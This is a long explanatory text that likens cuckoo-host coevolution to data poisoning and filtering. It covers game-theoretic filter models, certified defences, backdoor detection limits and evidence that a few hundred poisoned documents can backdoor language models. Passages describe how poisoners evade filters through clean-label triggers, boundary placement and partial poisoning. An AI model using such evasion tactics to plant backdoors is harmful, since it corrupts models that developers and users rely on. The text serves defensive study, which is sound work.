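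This means Rothstein's two groups of cowbird hosts could instead be at equilibrium under a generalist parasite, and the wide range among cuckoo hosts could come from many separate pairings of one host with one specialised line of cuckoos. Takasu suggests checking whether hosts with the lowest thresholds have the strongest defences, which should be true at equilibrium but not if hosts merely lack rejecter genes. This is hard to test because few studies have measured the costs of rejection or the abundance of hosts well enough. Cowbirds also spread across much of North America only in the past two centuries, so some of their newer hosts may be lagging in evolving defences.

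### How close mimicry gets

Takasu's models divide hosts into those that reject and those that don't. Servedio and Lande's *Coevolution of an avian host and its brood parasite* instead lets three things evolve gradually: the appearance of the cuckoo's egg, the appearance of the host's egg, and how readily the host discards an unusual one. In their model, "size" stands for appearance in general. The numbers of hosts and cuckoos also change.

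Servedio and Lande's model reaches a stable state in which the cuckoo's egg imperfectly resembles the host's, the host's egg has shifted slightly away from the cuckoo's, and the host discriminates weakly. Mimicry usually evolves further and faster than either host response. A likely reason is that every cuckoo egg ends up in a host's nest, where a poor match can be fatal, while many hosts never encounter a cuckoo egg and risk losing their own eggs if they discriminate strictly. Servedio and Lande see support for both explanations of why hosts accept cuckoo eggs. The weak discrimination at equilibrium fits the equilibrium explanation, and the hosts' slower response on the way there fits the lag explanation.

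*Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (Xu, Servedio and colleagues, 2023) models hosts that can also learn. It covers cowbirds and a single host species whose females each lay two clutches. A female compares the two largest eggs in her nest and may discard the largest. Her threshold is the size difference at which she discards it half the time. If she discards an egg from her first clutch, she lowers her threshold for the second, and she lowers it further the more the egg stood out. She does this even if the discarded egg was her own.

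In the model, learning and inherited strictness increase together, at least while learning is moderate, even though learning might be expected to make inherited strictness less necessary. Hosts that learn discard more cowbird eggs, so cowbirds evolve smaller eggs that better match the hosts' own. Those eggs no longer exceed the old threshold, which favours hosts that start out with a lower one. Larger clutches and more cowbirds also lead to lower thresholds.

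Mimicry improves in this way only if cowbirds are fairly scarce. Xu and colleagues assume that each cowbird lays ten eggs in ten different nests, so two cowbirds for every 100 hosts parasitise 20% of nests. At that rate, more learning at first makes the two kinds of egg more alike. With very strong learning, the cowbird eggs evolve to be smaller than the hosts' eggs, and the match worsens again. At six or ten cowbirds per 100 hosts (60% or 100% of nests), the cowbird eggs evolve to be smaller however much the hosts learn.

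The cause is the hosts' rule of discarding only the largest egg, which means a cowbird egg can never be too small for them. Once the cowbird's egg is usually the smaller one, a strict host mostly throws out its own, and in the runs with the strongest learning the threshold rises again. Xu and colleagues think that real hosts would probably change the rule and start discarding unusually small eggs. Mimicry would keep getting worse if they could not, and might alternately improve and decline if they could do so only slowly. The thrushes that reject only browner eggs follow a similar one-sided rule, so the assumption is not far-fetched, although it probably doesn't hold for size.

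Mimicry can also stop short of perfection because matching the host more closely can reduce the parasite's survival. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a cowbird egg survives best at a size of 24 and a host egg at about 20. A cowbird egg closer to the host's size is less likely to be thrown out but also less likely to survive. Cowbird eggs stop evolving toward the host's size at the point where the loss in survival from a further step would cancel the benefit of fewer rejections. Holen and Johnstone (2004) built a general model of mimicry in which drawbacks of this kind keep the resemblance imperfect. The stopping point also depends on how often hosts reject eggs, since a better match benefits the parasite less if they seldom do.

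*Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, a review of mimicry in general, compares 11 explanations for poor resemblance. Some mimics may look imperfect only to human eyes. Others may lack the necessary genes, may not have had time to improve, or may face trade-offs like the one above. The explanation with the most support so far is relaxed selection, in which the existing match is good enough that a better one would bring no further benefit. Takasu's cuckoos reach this position when the hosts stop rejecting. The review adds that researchers have examined only a few species thoroughly, so the relative importance of the explanations is still unclear.

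A host can also make its eggs harder to copy. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (Dixit, Lund and colleagues, 2023) attributes one parasite's imperfect match to host eggs that keep evolving away from it, even though the parasite itself evolves rapidly. Eggs are also harder to copy when their colours and patterns differ between females of one host species. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) explains that these differences act as egg signatures, which a parasite cannot match all at once. If a host species had four equally common types of egg, a parasite that copied one type perfectly and chose nests at random would match only a quarter of them. The models of Takasu, of Servedio and Lande, and of Xu and colleagues do not represent such signatures. In Takasu's terms, signatures lower m without requiring hosts to become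 better at telling eggs apart.

### When a second defence is worth having

A host that misses a cuckoo's egg could still refuse to feed the chick. Reed warblers reject eggs but raise any cuckoo chick that hatches. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia accept the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo but sometimes desert its chick. In *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, Britton (2009) knew of no host that rejected both eggs and chicks, and asked whether there was a reason other than a lack of time to evolve both defences.

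Britton's model compares hosts that reject nothing, only eggs, only chicks, or both. Each type's success falls as cuckoos become more common, at a rate that depends on its defence. A new type spreads if it does better than the existing one at the current number of cuckoos. Britton's model leaves out the genetics in Takasu's, but both have a range of conditions in which defended hosts gradually replace undefended ones while the number of cuckoos stays constant.

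The main result is what Britton calls strategy-blocking, in which one defence can make the parasite so rare that a second is no longer worth having, even if it would be worthwhile alone. Suppose that cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and that rejecting cuckoo chicks benefits hosts only when more than 10% of nests contain one (both figures are invented). A host without other defences would then benefit from rejecting chicks. But if the host already removes 80% of cuckoo eggs, only 4% of nests contain a cuckoo chick, and rejecting chicks would do more harm than good. The same arithmetic applies to a second data filter that screens only the documents the first has kept, because a smaller share of those documents is poisoned.

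Which defence blocks the other depends on how much the host loses by using each one. With figures for the reed warbler, egg rejection blocks chick rejection however rich the environment is, whereas with figures for the fairy-wren, chick rejection blocks egg rejection. Fairy-wrens lose much less than reed warblers by rejecting chicks, because they hatch their eggs faster and have a longer breeding season, so a pair that deserts a cuckoo chick has a good chance of raising another brood that year.

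Britton expects hosts to still benefit from having both defences where they produce many young relative to their death rate and the environment can support a large population. Such hosts can sustain so many parasites that a second defence is worthwhile even with the first in place. A host should also keep any defence that has no drawbacks, however many it already has.

Some defences exclude one another. A hedgehog, for example, cannot run away while rolled into a ball. Britton also models a host with two such defences and two kinds of parasite, each of which defeats one of them. When one defence becomes common, the parasite that defeats it spreads, which gives the other defence an advantage. This cycle repeats, so neither defence is permanently best.

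### Parasites that punish rejection

A host might also accept a foreign egg because rejecting it provokes the parasite. According to the "mafia" hypothesis, some parasites return to check on their egg and destroy the nest if the egg is gone. Great spotted cuckoos and brown-headed cowbirds do destroy host nests, but the reason is disputed. They may instead be "farming", destroying a clutch too advanced to parasitise so that the host lays a new one.

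*Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) models three kinds of parasite. Mafia parasites destroy a nest only after the host rejects their egg, then lay again in the replacement nest, and repeat this until the host accepts. Farmers destroy a nest before they lay but don't come back to punish rejection. The third kind never destroys nests. Hosts can always accept, always reject, accept only after retaliation, or accept after any destruction of their nest.

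In this model, a host that rejects once and then gives in does at least as well as one that always rejects, because continuing to resist a mafia parasite only loses more clutches. If farmers lay at least as many eggs as parasites that leave nests alone, the model reduces to two parasite strategies, mafia and farming, and two host strategies, always accepting and giving in after retaliation.

A mafia parasite uses one egg on a host that always accepts and two on a host that accepts only after retaliation. A farmer uses one egg per nest and succeeds only with hosts that always accept. If A is the share of hosts that always accept, and M and F are the numbers of eggs that a mafia parasite and a farmer lay in a season, their expected successes are M/(2 − A) and A × F. If a mafia parasite lays 75% as many eggs as a farmer, the two do equally well when half the hosts always accept. The mafia parasite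 does better when the share is lower, and the farmer does better when it is higher.

The populations don't settle at that point. Where farmers are common, hosts benefit from rejecting the first egg. That favours mafia parasites, and as they spread, it becomes safer for hosts to accept immediately. Once most hosts accept, parasites gain little from retaliation, and farmers take over again. The swings grow larger over time. Abou Chakra and colleagues compare this to evolutionary lag, since each side is always responding to what the other has just done. The cycles occur only if rejecting an egg harms the host less than raising the foreign chick. If rejection does more harm, hosts always accept, retaliation disappears, and the model reaches a steady state like the one in the equilibrium explanation.

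Abou Chakra and colleagues conclude that hosts which accept parasitism must be facing parasites that retaliate, which is too strong a claim outside their model. Its fitness formulas cover only hosts that a parasite has visited, so they omit the mistakes rejecters make in nests no parasite has visited. In Takasu's models, the losses from rejection are enough to make hosts accept when parasites are rare, without any threat from the parasite. The retaliation model also tracks only the proportion of each type, so successful rejection cannot reduce the total number of parasites. It leaves out the timing of nests within a season and represents the benefit of farming only as a larger number of eggs.

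## Game theory and statistics of poisoning and filtering

A data filter can influence how many documents poisoners plant, how well they disguise them, and whether they try at all. Game theory studies such decisions, where each side's best choice depends on the other's.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Some games have no equilibrium in which every player always makes the same move. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit a player who always plays rock, so in equilibrium both players choose at random, giving each move a probability of one third. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. In a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds after seeing it.

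### Why a filter should be unpredictable

*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) models a filter that removes outliers. Each training example is a point in space. The filter operator finds the centre of the data, chooses a radius and discards every point beyond it. At the same time, the poisoner decides how far from the centre to place a fixed number of poisoned points.

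A poisoned point that survives the filter does more damage the farther out it lies. The operator also pays for the clean points that the filter discards, and pays more the smaller the radius. The operator's total loss is

loss = (sum of E(r) over the surviving poisoned points) + Γ(θ)

A poisoned point's distance from the centre is r, E(r) is the damage it does, θ is the filter's radius and Γ(θ) is the harm from losing clean data. The game is zero-sum, so the poisoner gains whatever the operator loses.

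If the operator always uses the same radius and the poisoner knows it, the poisoner puts every point just inside the boundary, where a surviving point does the most damage. The operator would then do better to shrink the radius slightly and exclude them all, and the poisoner would respond by moving inward. Eventually, shrinking the radius further would do more harm by removing clean data than it would prevent by removing poisoned points. The operator would then do better to widen the radius, and the cycle would repeat. Ou and Samavi conclude that, except in a rare coincidence, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

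A small example with invented numbers shows how randomising helps. The poisoner has 100 points, and the operator can use a strict filter or a loose one. A point just inside the strict boundary does 1 unit of damage and survives either filter. A point just inside the loose boundary does 2 units but survives only the loose filter. The strict filter also discards extra clean data worth 40 units. The operator's losses are:

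| | Poison at the strict boundary | Poison at the loose boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 140 | 40 |
| Loose filter | 100 | 200 |

Against a poisoner who adapts, an operator loses 140 by always using the strict filter and 200 by always using the loose one. An operator who uses each filter half the time loses 120 on average, wherever the poisoner puts the points. Poison then does no more damage on average than if the operator always used the strict filter, and the operator loses the extra clean data only half the time.

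At the equilibrium, the poisoner puts 20 of the 100 points at the loose boundary. The strict filter then prevents 40 units of damage and loses 40 units of clean data, so the operator has no reason to prefer either filter.

With more radii, Ou and Samavi find that E(θ) times the probability that the filter is at least as loose as θ must be the same for every radius the operator uses. In the example, the product is 1 × 1 for the strict filter and 2 × ½ for the loose one. If the products differed, the poisoner would put all the poisoned points at the boundary with the largest product.

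Ou and Samavi tested the idea on Spambase, a public dataset of 4,601 emails, with a poisoner who controlled 20% of the training data. Their algorithm removed 5.8% of the data about half the time and 15.7% the rest of the time, for an accuracy of 85.6%. Using three radii instead of two raised this to 86.1%, and adding more made little difference. Both accuracies were higher than any fixed filter achieved against a poisoner who knew its radius.

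The advantage depends on keeping each draw secret, although the poisoner may know the probabilities. The advantage is also an average, so it is less reassuring to a developer who trains one very expensive model and draws only once. The game-theoretic model also assumes that the most harmful points are the easiest to spot, which may not be true of a backdoor.

### Filtering in repeated rounds

Many operators collect data continually, so they and the poisoners can learn from earlier rounds. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models a data collector who trims extreme values in every round and a poisoner who knows the previous round's cut-off. The collector loses P through the poison that gets in and T through the honest values that trimming removes. At the balance point, P equals T, and trimming further adds more to T than it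 takes off P.

In a single round, the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The poisoner attacks hard and the collector trims hard, although both would do better with mild poisoning and light trimming. When the game is repeated, a truce becomes possible because the collector can punish a poisoner who breaks it. Fu and colleagues propose two strategies for the collector. Under "Tit-for-tat", the collector trims lightly until data quality falls too far, then trims strictly from then on. Under "Elastic", the collector adjusts the cut-off each round according to how far the poisoner strayed in the previous round.

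Whether the poisoner keeps to the truce depends on how reliably the collector notices violations. Let g be the poisoner's gain per round from breaking the truce, δ the part of it given up by complying, d the value of the next round relative to this one, and p the chance that a violation goes unnoticed. In the long run, complying is worth (g − δ)/(1 − d) and violating is worth g/(1 − dp). The poisoner therefore complies if

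δ < g × (d − dp)/(1 − dp)

If d is 0.9 and the collector notices half of all violations, the poisoner will give up as much as 82% of the gain to keep the truce. The figure falls to 47% if the collector notices one in ten, and to zero if the collector notices none.

Fu and colleagues also predict that both sides' payoffs will oscillate under the Elastic strategy. They derive this from an axiom that the contest obeys the principle of least action, a law of mechanics. They justify the axiom by analogy rather than deriving it from the players' incentives.

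In experiments on grouping similar data points, accepting everything worked best when poison made up at most 1% of the data, because every form of trimming did more harm than good. This matches the critical rate in the bird models. In a classification test with an attack ratio of 40%, accuracy was 95.5% without trimming, 94.9% with a fixed cut-off that the poisoner knew, and 96.1% with tit-for-tat, compared with 96.8% on unpoisoned data. The differences are small and the dataset had only 600 examples, but the predictable cut-off did worse than no trimming even with this much poison.

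A truce still lets in a moderate amount of poison, which is tolerable if the damage grows gradually with the amount, as it does for the averages and groupings that Fu and colleagues study. But an attack like the one Souly and colleagues tested, which needs only a few hundred documents, could succeed without breaking the truce. Partial poisoning is also the attacker's best response in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), where a central server gives less weight to contributions that look poisoned.

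### Putting a price on attack and defence

In the games above, the poisoner always attacks, but Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, let the attacker choose not to. In their game, a group of vehicles jointly trains a model to recognise false safety messages. The poisoned examples make the model accept some false messages as genuine, and the defence relabels or removes suspicious examples.

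The attack succeeds with probability r_A if nobody defends and r_D if somebody does, and Δ is the difference between them. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D. The outcome depends on how these compare:

- If an attack costs more than r_A, nobody attacks and nobody defends.
- If it costs less than r_D, attacking pays even against a defence. The defender then always defends if c_D is below Δ and never does if it is above.
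- If it costs something between r_D and r_A, and c_D is below Δ, both sides randomise.

When both sides randomise, the attacker attacks with probability c_D/Δ and the defender defends with probability (r_A − c_A)/Δ, where c_D and c_A are the costs of defending and attacking, r_A is the chance that an attack succeeds without a defence, and Δ is the amount by which a defence cuts that chance. As an invented example, suppose a defence costs 0.06 and cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20%, and an attack costs 0.5. The attacker then attacks 10% of the time, and the defender defends half the time.

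Defending loses C = c_D when there is no attack and gains B = Δ − c_D when there is one, so the attack probability C/(C + B) equals c_D/Δ, the birds' critical rate. In the model of Takasu and colleagues, parasitism also settles at the rate where rejecting and accepting do equally well.

As long as both sides randomise, cheaper or more effective defences make attacks rarer, but a higher attack cost doesn't, because the defender responds to it by defending less often. A higher attack cost stops attacks altogether only once it exceeds r_A.

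Sagduyu and colleagues leave clean accuracy out of the defender's payoff because the defence barely changed it in their tests. An operator whose filter discards useful data could add that loss to c_D, which would raise the equilibrium rate of attack. Ou and Samavi explicitly penalise discarding clean data, as do Fu and colleagues.

### How much damage a filter can let through

An equilibrium describes what happens if both sides choose well, whereas a certificate gives an upper limit on the damage whatever the poisoner does. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate such limits for a model trained on filtered data. The poisoner knows the clean data and the training method, and can add points equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean data. The poisoner aims to worsen the model's overall performance, not to plant a backdoor.

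Their bound uses the fact that training picks the model with the lowest loss (a measure of error) on all the data it receives. Take any candidate model θ. Its loss on the poisoned dataset is at most

U(θ) = (average loss on clean data) + ε × (loss on the worst point that the filter accepts)

The trained model fits the poisoned dataset at least as well as θ does, and its loss on the clean data cannot exceed its loss on the whole dataset. U(θ) is therefore also an upper bound on the trained model's loss on clean data. If some model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 1 on any point the filter accepts, 3% poison can raise the trained model's loss on clean data to at most 0.08.

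To find a tight bound on the damage from poisoning, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly look for the worst point for the current model that the filter would accept, then adjust the model to handle it. The points they collect also form an attack. If that attack does almost as much damage as the bound allows, no other attack can do much more.

The results depended heavily on the data. With a filter that knew the true centre of each class, no tested attack pushed the error above 4% on two image datasets, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On a set of film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has many irrelevant features, which gave the poisoner more ways to do damage with data that didn't look unusual.

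A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. At 30% poison, an attack on one of the image datasets shifted the estimated centre so that the filter let through points it should have excluded, and the error rose from 1% to 40%. The certificates still held at 5% poison or less. A bird that looks for the odd egg in a clutch has a similar weakness, because the clutch it compares each egg with includes the parasite's.

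The calculation leaves out the harm of removing clean data, because Steinhardt and colleagues assume that losing clean outliers barely changes the model. Yet they set each filter's cut-off so that about 30% of the clean points fell outside it. The bound also requires a type of loss function that large neural networks do not have.

Most later certificates rely on changing the training method instead of filtering. Randomised smoothing, for example, trains models on many random samples of the data, often with added noise, and averages their predictions, so altering a few examples has little effect on the result. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends this to poisoners who face several limits at once: how many examples they alter, how much they alter each one, and how much they can change the input when they use the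 backdoor. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) provides exact certificates for ordinary training.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider a poisoner who can change only the labels of training examples. They prove that finding the smallest number of label changes needed to alter one chosen prediction is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. They therefore compute upper and lower limits on that number.

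### Why a backdoor can look like ordinary data

A filter has to be based on some idea of how poisoned data differ from clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this idea cannot come from the data alone. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large image dataset and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures containing a hat as cats. Nothing was wrong with any altered picture in itself, because each was a plausible picture of a cat.

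They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. The pictures labelled "tennis ball" in the unaltered dataset can lead a model to give that label to a picture of something else when a ball is added to it. A planted trigger and a natural association of this kind work the same way in the model, so without further assumptions a detector has no basis for removing one and keeping the other.

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption that a poisoner can try to violate. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representation, but a poisoner who knows this can make them blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but the hat is not. Still others assume that poisoned examples make the model less accurate on clean ones, but poisoned examples with correct labels need not do so.

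Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set includes one more such example. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one. Their detector worked against a range of standard attacks, but it would discard clean examples whenever the strongest feature was a natural one.

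*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, that except in very small problems, no detector can work against every possible adversary without some information about that adversary. This does not rule out detection in specific cases. In signal detection theory, an operator cannot calculate a likelihood ratio without some description of the poisoned documents. Birds face the same requirement, but generations of selection by a particular parasite can adapt them to what its eggs look like.

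Assuming that anything rare is suspicious would be costly, because models learn a good deal from rare examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse this trade-off in a simplified model where the operator caps the influence of extreme examples at a level τ. A higher cap preserves more of what the rare clean examples teach but gives poison more influence. The error from capping clean data shrinks as τ^(−β), while the error from poison grows as ετ^γ, where ε is the share of poison and β and γ describe the data and the attack. The two errors balance when

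τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β + γ))

If β and γ are both 1, a hundredfold drop in the share of poison should raise the cap tenfold. A bird's acceptance threshold moves in the same direction when parasitism becomes rarer. The resulting damage from poison is proportional to ε^(2β/(β + γ)), or to ε in this example, whereas standard smooth models of learning make it proportional to ε². The difference matters when poison is rare, because removing nine-tenths of it reduces the damage by 90% rather than 99%.

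Halder and colleagues also trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that overall quality declined as a fractional power of ε. They hypothesize that this happens because limited training time acts like the cap. They did not study backdoors.

### How much poison a task can tolerate

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a different limit that applies even to the best possible defence. They conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to make a prediction accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate at most N/n poisoned ones, to within a constant factor. With a million examples, the limit would be on the order of 10,000 for a prediction that takes 100 clean examples to learn, and 100 for one that takes 10,000.

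Intuitively, once N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n will contain about one of them, so the learner can no longer rely on getting a clean sample. More formally, if two possible states of the world require different predictions and their data differ in a share δ of examples, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. A poisoner who alters δN examples can make one state look exactly like the other. If n is close to 1/δ, then δN is close to N/n.

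Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for several simplified classification problems but not in general. Defences based on voting come close to the limit. They divide the training set into separate parts, train a model on each and take the majority prediction. Each poisoned example can corrupt only one vote, and splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n votes. Learning methods that need fewer examples allow more parts. Better use of the same images doubled the number of poisoned examples that the defence was guaranteed to tolerate on one image dataset and tripled it on another.

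The limit applies to one prediction at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the limit overestimates how much an attack can reduce a model's overall accuracy, because the poisoned examples that spoil one prediction may not affect another.

The conjecture is compatible with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough to poison models of very different sizes. Although N/n grows with the training set, it is the amount of poison the best defence could tolerate, and ordinary training may tolerate far less.

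The difference affects how much harm a false rejection does. If vulnerability depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean documents, discarding clean ones increases it. A filter that removes a share R of the poisoned documents and F of the clean ones multiplies the ratio by (1 − R)/(1 − F). The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested kept 5.5% of the altered pages and 7.2% of the originals, so it would reduce the ratio by only about a quarter. If vulnerability depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, what matters is that the pipeline removed 94.5% of the altered pages, and a poisoner would have to plant about 18 times as many to make up for it.

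*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the error a poisoner can add to one prediction when no rule fits the data perfectly. If the poisoner can alter a share η of the examples, the added error is roughly √(dη), where d measures how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is. With d at 10 and η at 0.1%, this is about 10 percentage points, ignoring constants. If a perfect rule exists, the error is on the order of dη, or 1 point.

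Only a learner that randomises can achieve the √(dη) limit. Suppose a learner predicts a coin toss from a record of earlier tosses. A fixed rule must switch from "tails" to "heads" at some exact count, so if the coin is nearly fair, a poisoner can change the prediction by altering a few tosses. If the learner instead raises the probability of guessing "heads" gradually as the count rises, altering a few tosses changes that probability only slightly.

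Unlike Ou and Samavi's random filter, this method can work even if the poisoner sees the random numbers in advance, because the underlying source of the data is fixed before the learner draws those numbers. Nobody can therefore choose a source that suits a particular draw.

### Where the bird models differ

A cuckoo lays its egg before the host inspects it. Souly and colleagues describe the same order in poisoning, where the attacker chooses the documents and the defender can then examine both the dataset and the finished model. But the defender may be the first to commit to a strategy. A developer who publishes a filtering pipeline and keeps using it has committed to it before the next poisoner writes anything. Steinhardt and colleagues assume a fully informed attacker because security that relies on secrecy tends to fail. A cuckoo doesn't know a warbler's threshold for rejecting eggs, and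 its own eggs reflect how hosts treated earlier generations.

| Model | Who commits first | Charge for good items lost | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takasu and colleagues | Neither; both evolve | Yes | Numbers of cuckoos and hosts, share of rejecters |
| Ou and Samavi | Neither; both choose at once | Yes | Filter radius, position of poison |
| Fu and colleagues | Each responds to the last round | Yes | Cut-off, position of poison |
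| Sagduyu and colleagues | Neither; both choose at once | Not separately | Chances of attacking and defending |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Operator | No | Position of poison |

None of the four poisoning models has a population of poisoners that grows when attacks succeed and shrinks when they fail. The closest equivalent is the attack probability in Sagduyu and colleagues' game, which can adjust immediately, whereas a cuckoo population takes years.

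*Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the bird models. In its model of cyberattacks in general, strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population of attackers and a population of defenders, both of fixed size. Among 100,000 randomly generated games, the most common stable outcome, at 39.8%, was that everyone attacks and everyone defends. Small fines for attackers made it more common for everyone to defend and nobody to attack.

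Mixtures of attacking and not attacking were never stable in the cyberattack games, whereas rejecters and accepters coexist stably in the model of Takasu and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the assumption in the cyberattack model that defenders benefit from defending even when nobody attacks. A bird that tries to reject eggs from a nest with no cuckoo egg can only lose. If defending without an attack left defenders worse off, the same equations would make the shares of attackers and defenders cycle around a balance point without settling. A filter that discards useful documents is like the bird, because it does harm even when there is no poison to find.

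## Experiments with eggs in wild nests

Biologists can test the models' predictions about what a bird will do with a strange egg by putting one in its nest. In a typical experiment, a researcher replaces one egg in a clutch with a foreign egg and checks the nest for about six days. The researcher records a rejection if the foreign egg disappears while the bird goes on incubating the others, or if the bird buries the egg or abandons the nest. If the egg is still in an active nest at the end, the bird has accepted it. Nests that predators empty in the meantime don't count. Biologists had tested more than 10,000 nests in roughly this way by 2014, when Moskát, Bán and Hauber published *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*.

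Rothstein, who used the method on North American birds in the 1970s, considered it more reliable than watching naturally parasitised nests. In those nests, a host may remove an egg before anyone sees it. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995) found in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* that 27% of the cuckoo egg rejections they recorded happened within two days of laying. An observer who first arrived on the third day would count those nests as unparasitised, and so underestimate how common parasitism and rejection are.

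### How the choice of egg affects the result

The foreign egg can be a clay or plastic model, an egg of another species, an egg from another nest of the same species, or one of the host's own eggs, painted. Lotem and colleagues compared several of these kinds of egg in the nests of great reed warblers, larger relatives of the reed warbler, on river banks near Nagano in central Japan.

| Egg in the nest | Nests where the host rejected it | Average time to rejection |
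|---|---|---|
| Real cuckoo egg | 48 of 78 (61.5%) | 3.7 days |
| Clay model of a cuckoo egg | 26 of 35 (74%) | 2.8 days |
| Host egg painted light brown | 55 of 70 (79%) | 2.1 days |
| Host egg painted dark brown | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1.5 days |

The less an egg looked like the warblers' own, the more often and the sooner they rejected it. They accepted 38.5% of real cuckoo eggs but only 6% of dark brown ones, so most of the birds that accepted a cuckoo egg would probably have rejected a dark brown one. This fits the idea that each bird has an acceptance threshold and a good match falls within the thresholds of many birds. It also suggests that this population, unlike the one in the model of Takasu and colleagues, isn't made up of birds that always reject and birds that always accept.

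How often a species rejects foreign eggs depends on the egg. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports on a population where cuckoos use both great reed warblers and reed warblers as hosts. Great reed warblers rejected 92.9% of eggs painted plain brown or blue, but only 13.6% of unpainted eggs from other great reed warblers' nests. For reed warblers, the figures were 61.8% and 3.6%.

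The egg's material also affects the results, since hosts that puncture eggs to remove them struggle with hard models. *Costly conspicuousness reveals benefits of sexual dimorphism in brood parasitic diederik cuckoos* describes painting a real egg to avoid this. Ye and Yang (2026), in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, add that hard models can hide weak rejection, because a bird with little motivation may give up. A model that looks unlike any cuckoo egg can also exaggerate rejection, a problem that *Defense behavior of two closely related but geographically distant host species* raises about its own blue eggs. Comparisons that use the same egg under different conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single rejection rate.

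### Warnings that make a host stricter

A host that adjusts its threshold to the risk should reject the same egg more often when parasitism seems more likely. Davies describes a test of this with reed warblers, which rejected 3% of mimetic model eggs when they had no warning and 56% when the researchers also placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest.

A warbler that knew a cuckoo had laid in its nest should always reject the egg, but 44% did not. However, seeing a cuckoo doesn't prove parasitism, because cuckoos sometimes visit nests only to inspect them. On Davies's payoffs, a warbler should switch to rejecting when the chance of parasitism reaches 19%. At the British average of 6% parasitism, seeing a cuckoo would raise the chance to that level if cuckoos are about four times as likely to be seen at a parasitised nest as at an unparasitised one. Nobody knows how warblers judge the risk, so the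 experiment confirms the direction of the change in their behaviour better than its size.

One warning is not always enough. At Wicken Fen in 2013 and 2014, when cuckoos parasitised only about 5% of nests, researchers gave 82 pairs of reed warblers different combinations of warnings. They placed a wooden cuckoo, or a wooden parrot as a harmless control, at each pair's own nest. They also placed a wooden cuckoo or parrot on a neighbour's territory and played recorded alarm calls, which brought the pair over to look. To imitate parasitism, they painted forty small brown spots on one of each pair's eggs.

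Only 14 pairs rejected an egg, and rejection increased only among pairs that had seen a cuckoo both at their own nest and at a neighbour's. A follow-up with 32 pairs tested whether seeing a cuckoo twice could explain the increase. Pairs that saw one in each place rejected eggs more often than pairs that saw one twice at their own nest. The two experiments produced only 22 rejections in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

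The likelihood-ratio rule could explain this. Suppose each warning triples the odds that a nest is parasitised (an invented figure). At a base rate of 5%, one warning raises the chance of parasitism to 14%, which is below the critical rate, and two independent warnings raise it to 32%. At a base rate of 20%, a single warning raises it to 43%. This matches earlier results from Wicken Fen, where a cuckoo at the nest was enough to increase rejection when parasitism was common but not when it was rare.

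The same experiments give a rough estimate of how often warblers reject the wrong egg. Of the 22 pairs that rejected any eggs, three removed only their own, and a fourth removed one of its own along with the painted egg. Counting only the first three gives an error rate of 14%, about half the 30% in Davies's payoffs, although the painted egg may have been easier to pick out than a mimetic model.

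Rejecting an obvious foreign egg can also make a host more likely to reject a less obvious one. Hauber, Moskát and Bán (2006), in *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs*, added spots to great reed warblers' own eggs and left the background colour visible. The birds usually accepted these eggs, but those that had already rejected a completely painted egg later rejected spotted ones within the same laying period.

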